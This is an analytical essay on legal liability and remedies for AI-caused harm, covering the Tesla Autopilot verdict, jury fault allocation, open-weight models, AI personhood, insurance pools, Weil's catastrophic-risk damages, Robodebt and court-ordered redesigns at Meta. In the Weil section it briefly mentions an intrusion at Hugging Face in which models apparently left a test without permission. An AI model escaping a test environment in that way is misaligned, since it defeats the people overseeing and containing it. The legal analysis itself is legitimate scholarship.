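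Sanctioning lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented does not change the software. Courts have now dealt with hundreds of such filings, so developers can hardly call the mistake unforeseeable. A chatbot that linked each case it cited to a public database, and marked those it could not find, would probably prevent more of these mistakes than further fines would.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Juries sometimes have to assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but it needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with a young couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

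Tesla was the developer, and McGee was both owner and user. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes three more safety features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

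Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the company said no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The Chamber adds in its brief that braking for objects outside the lane might make a car stop for imaginary hazards and be hit from behind. This is a good argument about braking, but it does little to defend the other two features. Tesla also relied on having met industry standards. Florida law does judge a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product, but a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

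In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The sums below are based on those shares and the losses given in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

| | Full amount | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
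| Total compensation | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $86.43 million | $242.57 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Virginia Business, so his column shows his share of the loss, not the amount he paid.

The jury could award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. These damages came to $200 million, more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed but only about 0.02% of the company's market value, which was then roughly $1 trillion.

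### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending after filing its own brief that month, and no decision has been reported since.

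The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages, partly because the jury found McGee mostly at fault. McGee's greater fault is a good reason for Tesla to pay less of the compensation, and the jury had already allowed for it, but it is a weaker reason to spare Tesla punishment, because punishment should depend on what Tesla itself knew and did. The group's other arguments, that Tesla met industry standards and kept improving its warnings, are more relevant to how badly the company behaved.

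The division of fault may also affect the punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensation. Tesla says the cap should be based on its own $42.57 million share of the compensation, which would reduce the punitive damages to $127.71 million and its total bill to $170.28 million. A cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensation, which would make its total bill $85.14 million.

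### If Tesla had to pay the driver's share

Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), each party pays according to its percentage of fault. Many other places use joint and several liability for at least some claims, which lets the victim collect the whole loss from any party at fault. That party can then try to recover the others' shares.

Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the full $129 million in compensation from Tesla, about three times the share the jury assigned it. Punitive damages would have raised the total to $329 million, less a credit for what McGee had already paid to settle. HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019) explains that Florida gives such credits only where liability is joint and several. If McGee had settled for $1 million, Tesla would have owed $328 million. Tesla would probably have had trouble recovering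 McGee's share from him, because settling usually protects a defendant from such claims.

Hardly any driver could pay $86 million, so the choice between the two rules is mostly about who should bear the loss when McGee can't pay. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and did nothing wrong, whereas the jury found that a defect in Tesla's product had helped cause their injuries. It seems fairer for Tesla to bear that loss.

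The objection to making each defendant liable for the whole loss is that a company with a tiny share of the fault could end up paying for everything. Tesla's lawyers wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", and Fortune (2025) reports that carmakers developing self-driving features fear having to pay for the harm such drivers cause. Some states compromise by imposing full liability only on defendants above a certain share of fault. Pennsylvania generally sets the threshold at 60%, so a company with 33% of the fault would pay only its own share.

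Drivers' share of the fault should fall as cars do more of the driving. Hanson Bridgett points out that a fully autonomous truck will have no driver to take two-thirds of the fault. The developer and the company running the truck would have to divide all of it between them.

### Where jurors put the AI's share

The jury in *Benavides* could not assign a percentage of the responsibility to Autopilot, because an AI system is not a legal person. But Carro and Lagnado found that many people blame AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when the law rules it out.

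The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and registered their main predictions in advance. Each participant judged two of four fictional accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the user and the AI itself. They were then told that the AI could not bear fault and asked to divide the fault again. Finally, they learned rules for converting fault into payments and divided it once more, with a calculator showing what each party would pay.

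About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one accident. Three of them started with the same percentages for the leaked manuscript but redistributed the AI's 15% very differently. The last column assumes a loss of $100,000 and a rule that deducts the victim's own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Most the victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
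| Participant who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Participant who raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| Participant who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

The researchers found that in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of fault moved to the victim, the user or both. That figure includes people who simply raised everyone else's share in proportion. The victim or user took on more than a proportional increase in 27% of cases.

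Which figure is more worrying depends on whether the company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. If it should, the company ought to absorb the whole 15%, and 73% is the relevant figure. Courts already add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The combined 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer was liable for the whole loss. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, courts would usually divide its share among the other parties in proportion to their fault, and 27% is the relevant figure.

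The victims in all four stories had contributed to their own losses. One, for instance, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Jurors might be less willing to shift fault to a bystander such as Angulo. In two of the stories, the researchers also intended the company to have no part in causing the harm, so participants had a reason not to assign it the AI's share of the fault.

The last part of the study looked at fault thresholds that bar victims from compensation. In a few American states, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, and in many others the cutoff is about 50%. A juror who dislikes such a rule could change the percentages to avoid it, but few participants seem to have done so. After they learned of a threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour, compared with 3 of 131 where participants had not heard of one. The researchers estimated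 that learning of a threshold made an outcome that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. None of the four rules they tested had a clear effect by itself.

Participants who crossed a threshold didn't mention the money. One cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and repeated the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% by assuming it had promised to keep data safe, which was not in the story. But many participants had started too far from a threshold for a small change to matter, and none had to argue with other jurors. The study therefore gives only modest evidence that real juries would ignore these rules.

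Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would protect a victim when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because the court deducts the victim's share from the damages before anybody pays. Instructing jurors to count the AI's conduct as the company's would deal with both problems, provided the law accepted the comparison between an AI and an employee.

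### Layers of intent

Juries usually get little guidance on how to choose the percentages. Hilbert proposes tracing the decisions people made at five layers of an AI system:

1. Someone chose the objective, which tells the system what to aim for during training.
2. The developer chose the data and trained the system's behaviour.
3. The company offering the system chose its audience, instructions and safeguards.
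4. The user chose what to ask.
5. The people running or using the system chose how closely to watch it and whether to act when it failed.

A court would then ask at each layer whether the party's conduct was intentional or at least careless, whether it foreseeably contributed to the harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. The more specifically a party intended the output, the greater its responsibility. Hilbert compares a language model to a die. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face has chosen the result, while the maker of an ordinary die has chosen only the range of results but is still responsible for selling it to people whom an unlucky roll might hurt.

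This is a useful reply to companies that say nobody chose the harmful words. In the hospital case, a court applying it would examine the engineers who decided how to score a missing test, the managers who wrote the protocol and whoever ignored later complaints. It also explains why a supplier of underlying technology might be liable, as Megan Garcia alleged Google was.

Hilbert uses the word "intention" too broadly. Engineers who never thought about late blood tests did not intend anything about them, and ordinary negligence describes their failure better. The proposal also shows that somebody made a choice at every layer, but Matthias could accept this and still deny that any of them knew enough to deserve blame. Hilbert lists investors among those who set the objective, although the law rarely makes investors pay more than they invested.

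The method's largest gap is that it gives no way to turn answers into percentages. Two juries could trace the same five layers, and one could assign the developer 20% of the responsibility while the other assigned 60%. Hilbert accepts that shares are hard to prove when several companies build one system, and points to American law on polluted sites, which can make a polluter prove that its share of the damage is smaller. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the companies, which have the records, rather than the patient.

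### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over the model, as Sony did over a Betamax video recorder once it was sold. The developer can no longer monitor or correct every copy.

The developer's remaining duties mostly come before release. It should test how the model behaves and how easily someone could remove its safeguards, since further training can often remove them cheaply. It should publish the weaknesses it finds. A developer that can correct its mistakes overnight may reasonably release a model with some uncertainty about its risks, but one that can never recall the model should be more certain before releasing it.

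Whoever runs a copy of an open model takes over the duties to monitor and correct it. A hospital that downloaded such a model and trained it to detect sepsis would be the owner of its copy and the developer of the changes it made. Hilbert argues that a developer's responsibility should shrink when others remove the developer's safeguards, and that clear warnings could move responsibility to those who deploy and use the model.

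Passing responsibility to the next party by warning them of a weakness seems fair when they can act on the warning. A hospital can read about the weakness and test for it. But a criminal who wants a model without safeguards will see the warning as a reason to use it, and the victim will probably never find out who ran the copy. The developer may then be the only party a court can reach, even though it no longer had control over how the model was used.

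Making developers pay for every crime committed with their open models would go too far, because only very large companies could then afford to publish one. Open models let hospitals keep patients' records on their own computers and let outside researchers examine how a model works. Hilbert adds that they can help when closed models refuse a task on safety grounds. A better test is whether the developer could have foreseen a serious harm and whether the release made that harm much easier than it already was. The first open model that can break into hardened networks could add a great deal of danger, while a model that only repeats what older models can do adds little.

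The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial free software, which protects hobbyists, but a company that builds such software into a product can still be liable for defects in the software. The victim can then sue a company that chose the model and earned money from it. If an anonymous user harms someone with a free copy of a model, the victim has no claim under the directive.

### Making the AI system a legal person

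Some people have suggested letting victims sue the AI system itself when they can't find a human defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and the Commission did not adopt it.

Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI system with the same status could hold money or an insurance policy, and a patient could claim against it without working out which of eight suppliers was at fault. Legal personhood might suit an agent that trades for years through its own accounts. It would also provide a defendant in Matthias's cases, where no person deserves blame.

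The main objection is that owners would use the AI system to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this in 2017. An owner could place a risky agent in a legal person with almost no money and collect the profits, leaving victims with little chance of compensation. Business owners have used companies in a similar way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement was not enough by itself to make him personally liable.

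Personhood could also cost victims money in an ordinary case. In the leaked manuscript case, the victim bears 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If each party pays only its own share and the AI has no money, the victim of a $100,000 loss can recover at most $75,000. If the company is liable for its AI's share, the victim can recover $90,000. Jurors' willingness to blame AI therefore harms victims unless someone who can pay is liable for the AI's share.

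Legislators could require every AI system recognised as a legal person to have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might cause. But they could impose the same requirement on owners, who would then still have a reason to supervise their systems. Hilbert considers personhood unnecessary while people choose AI systems' objectives, and would reconsider only if a system could replace its objectives with ones that no human choice had shaped. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as persons.

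## Getting compensation and correction to those harmed

Dividing responsibility fairly doesn't help a patient who cannot prove fault or whose defendant cannot pay. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance makes it more likely that the liable party can pay. A no-fault fund pays injured people without making anyone liable.

### Strict liability

The sepsis patient would only have to prove the injury and that the system caused it. The company or the hospital, depending on the law, would then pay. English judges established a rule of this kind in 1868, after a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and American courts apply one to blasting with explosives. The usual reason is that some activities remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, claimants must also prove a defect.

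Strict liability also gives a company a financial reason to consider doing less of an activity that causes accidents, because it must pay for every one. Under negligence, as Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no such reason.

Causation remains as hard to prove as before, and money cannot undo some harms. In *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, Ulgen therefore combines strict liability with a precautionary model that would restrict uses of AI that threaten serious or irreversible harm. Ulgen rejects a permissive model, in which companies deploy AI freely and society bears the harm.

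### Compulsory insurance

Most countries make drivers buy liability insurance, and legislators could require the same of anyone who sells or runs a high-risk AI system. The developer or owner would pay a premium. When someone harmed, such as a patient, made a claim, the insurer would investigate and pay up to the policy's limit.

Insurance doesn't change what the patient has to prove, so it works best with a simple liability rule. In 2018, Britain passed a law combining the two for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

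People may take less care when an insurer pays for their accidents. Insurers limit this by charging careless customers more, making them pay the first part of each loss and insisting on precautions. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover the hospital until the hospital had tested the sepsis model on its own records. But to set a sensible price, insurers need to know how often a system fails and how much harm follows, and they have little such data on AI.

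Some insurers are reluctant to cover harm from AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI.

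An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake. Car crashes mostly happen independently of one another, but one bad update to a model used by 300 hospitals could injure patients in all of them on the same night.

A few specialists see an opportunity in insuring AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for chatbot errors. But if too few insurers follow, a law requiring insurance would effectively ban any system that nobody would insure.

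### The nuclear pool

Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would cover a reactor for only about $60 million. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government at first promised up to $500 million more. The industry now pays instead. Operators buy $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion.

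When regulators class a nuclear accident as extraordinary, the operator gives up its main defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. They still have to show that radiation caused their illness, which is difficult when a cancer appears 15 years later.

Each American nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, so they all have a reason to watch one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and rates plants. But the cap on their liability weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times what the American operators' pool could pay.

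Hilbert suggests the pool as one model for AI. It might suit the few companies that develop the most capable systems, because they are rich and understand one another's technology. But they are also fierce competitors, so they might not welcome one another's inspectors.

### The vaccine fund

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A tax on each dose funds the program, at 75 cents per disease prevented, so the tax on a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

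Someone who believes a vaccine injured them files a claim against the government, not the manufacturer, and a court official called a special master decides it. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If the claim matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine was the cause unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for suffering. It can pay the claimant's lawyer even if a reasonable claim fails.

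Hilbert notes that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. These settlements get money to people whose cases are uncertain, but the recipients don't learn whether the vaccine caused their injury.

The fund also gives manufacturers almost no financial reason to be careful, since they pay the same tax however many people their vaccines injure. Congress could rely on regulators to examine vaccines before they went on sale, whereas most AI products reach the public without that check. An AI fund could partly make up for this by raising a company's contributions after each successful claim.

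Writing the table would be harder. Officials could list "sepsis missed because the software ignored a late test", but they would struggle to define an entry for deaths after long conversations with a chatbot. Under a generous entry, families would be compensated for many suicides that had other causes, and under a strict one they would face the same dispute over causation as in court.

### Weil's proposal

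None of these arrangements could compensate people for a disaster that killed millions. The law professor Gabriel Weil starts from this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company can't lose more than its total assets, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent harm that far exceeds them.

Weil would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for the harm their systems cause and require them to carry insurance. When a system causes a modest harm in a way that could have ended in an uninsurable disaster, he would also have courts add punitive damages for the risk the developer took, even if nobody had acted maliciously.

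Suppose a flaw in a newly released AI system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion, most of which the company would otherwise ignore. If the same flaw is likely to cause about five smaller accidents, adding $200 million to the damages awarded for each would make the company take the whole $1 billion into account.

The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. The known damage was limited, but models that leave a test without permission might have done much worse. But Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, and a court can't award damages unless someone does.

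There are several serious objections. Jurors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and if they chose one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the damages would be ten times as high. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in 2007 it barred juries from using them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Legislation might help, but the same constitutional limits would apply.

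A start-up that can't pay for a disaster may not be able to pay $200 million for a near miss either. Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address this, but insurers have been excluding AI from their policies, and California and New York generally don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

Heavy damages could also drive useful products off the market, as excessive fines can. This is a strong argument against applying the rule to the sepsis model, whose mistakes are small enough for ordinary damages to cover. The argument is much weaker for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

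The cost of insurance would hurt small developers most, and large companies might welcome having fewer competitors. Requiring insurance only for models above a certain level of capability would spare most small firms. Small firms above that level would have a poor case for an exemption, because a disaster would kill just as many people whatever the size of the company that caused it.

Weil's idea seems better at preventing harm than at repairing it. The victim of a near miss could receive $200 million, mostly for dangers that other people faced. Legislators could send the money awarded for those dangers to a compensation fund.

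### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much victims can get when the defendant is a government that can pay and the unlawful act is easy to explain. The scheme used a fixed rule, not machine learning. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then had no income and claimed benefits from January. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$500 a fortnight, so the student seemed to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless the student could explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

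The Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives.

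Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the law, so nobody could plausibly blame an unpredictable machine. The proposal ministers took to Cabinet in 2015 omitted the warning and said the method of assessing income would not change. A tribunal later repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the government kept using the method.

| Date | What happened | Money | Form of reparation |
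|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | The government stopped the scheme | None | Satisfaction: an end to the violation |
| May 2020 | It announced refunds and later cleared unpaid debts | A$721 million | Restitution |
| June 2021 | A court approved the first class-action settlement | A$112 million | Compensation |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission published its report | None | Satisfaction: the facts |
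| September 2024 | The Public Service Commissioner apologised and published misconduct findings | None | Satisfaction: an apology and some sanctions |
| March 2026 | An anti-corruption inquiry named two officials | None | Satisfaction: more facts, but no prosecution |
| June 2026 | A court approved the second settlement | Up to A$475 million | Compensation |

The refunds came fairly quickly but only returned people's own money. Split equally, the first settlement would have given each of the 381,000 people less than A$300.

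The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, made public thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers could now allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two victims applied to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second that added more than four times as much compensation as the first. It also agreed to pay up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

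People whose money the government took can choose a fixed A$1,750 without evidence. Those who received a demand but paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Bereaved people can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and they became ill as a result. People who received a letter but were never given an unlawful debt get nothing.

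Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the dates for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individual payments. Someone who lost money in 2017 could therefore wait 11 years for full compensation.

Few individuals suffered consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. Two former department heads accounted for 25 of the breaches, but the Commission could not punish them because they had left the public service. Only four of the 12 still worked there. They faced reprimands, fines or demotions, but one retired before being penalised.

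The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people. It found that one official had intentionally misled another department in 2015 and that a second had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was too weak, and key admissions they made to the inquiry could not be used in a criminal trial. De Somerville called the outcome "grossly disappointing". Inquiries often face a trade-off, since people may speak more freely if their answers cannot be used to convict them, but prosecutors then have less usable evidence.

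The steps in the table included no rehabilitation, although the second settlement pays for psychiatric harm. Guarantees of non-repetition are incomplete. The government has changed how it prepares budget proposals and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, according to an Attorney-General's Department consultation paper. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would create that framework, which she complained still did not exist when she introduced the bill in September. The government also plans to regulate automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

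Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Taxpayers paid for it, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### Ordering a different design

A government can abolish a scheme that serves no purpose, but a company will usually want to keep selling its product, so a court may have to order changes to the product. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 remedies from lawsuits over technology, tobacco, opioids, policing and other matters in *Designing Technology Remedies*. They conclude that money alone is unlikely to prevent future harm, because rich companies can absorb the cost. Tech Justice Law, one of the three organisations behind the review, represents people suing chatbot companies and so has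 an interest in strong orders, but many of the review's recommendations have precedents.

Chapman and colleagues would start by banning the feature that caused the harm. Where a ban would go too far, they would make the safer setting the default, because most people never change their settings. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Meta's internal data showed that fewer than 2% of users adopted some optional safety tools, and that parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts. For chatbots, the review recommends giving minors a default version that doesn't imitate a human.

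An independent monitor would then check that the company complied, and could inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits. Courts have used such monitors to reform police departments, with mixed results. Chapman and colleagues also propose making companies measure harm, partly by leaving some users on an unchanged design for at least a year and comparing them with everyone else. This would partly address the candour problem, because a company could no longer avoid embarrassing results by cancelling the research.

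Other remedies come from older industries. Opioid makers had to stop rewarding staff for selling more pills, and a chatbot developer might have to stop paying bonuses based on how long people talk to its chatbot. Tobacco companies had to publish internal documents from lawsuits, which researchers have since used in hundreds of publications. A similar archive for AI would spare later families from proving everything again. Chapman and colleagues leave out staff training, which is common in settlements but hasn't been shown to improve design. They also leave out remedies that rely on users' consent, because people tire of the requests and stop thinking about them.

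A court in New Mexico has ordered some of these changes at Meta, mainly over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in penalties. Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported that in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people. Few other responses to technological harm provide rehabilitation, although this money won't necessarily reach the children who were hurt.

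The judge also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, mandatory warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). The court will supervise Meta for five years and receive public reports twice a year (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026).

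Biedscheid refused to ban infinite scrolling and autoplay. He reasoned that competitors use the same features, so a ban on Meta alone could unreasonably damage the company, and that a ban might conflict with free-speech law (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). A court can order changes only from the company in front of it, so legislation is a better way to deal with a design that a whole industry uses.

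Later that month Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. About $5 billion of this depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms, which is one way to deal with the judge's problem. The settlement also provides for an independent auditor, but according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, most of its recommendations won't bind Meta and the public is unlikely to see its reports. The auditor may leave after five years, so Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start* calls for a permanent regulator funded by the industry.

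### Giving those harmed a say

The people a remedy is supposed to protect can't object when it fails if only officials and lawyers see how it is working. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta, argues that someone independent has to measure the harm young people experience. Chapman and colleagues propose regular user surveys that outsiders run and the company pays for. They also want companies to answer complaints by a deadline and tell the person who complained what happened.

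The Robodebt victims could formally object before the court approved the second settlement. By March 2026 about 116,000 people had registered and 467 had objected, though most objections were not about the terms. Independent lawyers called contradictors examined the deal on the victims' behalf and thought it fair. Justice Jonathan Beach considered the objections and gave reasons for rejecting them. The victims had more of a say than most people harmed by AI get, but only after the lawyers had agreed the terms.

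Only about 125,000 people eventually registered, fewer than three in ten of the number who had received unlawful debts. One objector pointed out that the first settlement had not required registration and that poor and vulnerable people might not realise they now had to sign up. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. Under a fairer rule, the government would have sent the fixed payment automatically to everyone whose money it had taken, since it could identify them from its own records.

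The vaccine programme involves victims earlier. Its advisory commission has nine voting members, and the law reserves two seats for parents or other representatives of children whom vaccines injured or killed. An AI compensation fund could do the same, and so could a court appointing a monitor. These members would need independent technical advice and pay for their time, or the company's experts would dominate the discussion. The Robodebt court recognised the need to pay victims for their time when it awarded A$20,000 to each of the six people who had led the class action.

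Taking part should also be optional. Some people want to question the company and help redesign its product, while others want to be paid and never hear about it again. The sepsis patient, who is on dialysis, might reasonably not want to sit on a committee.
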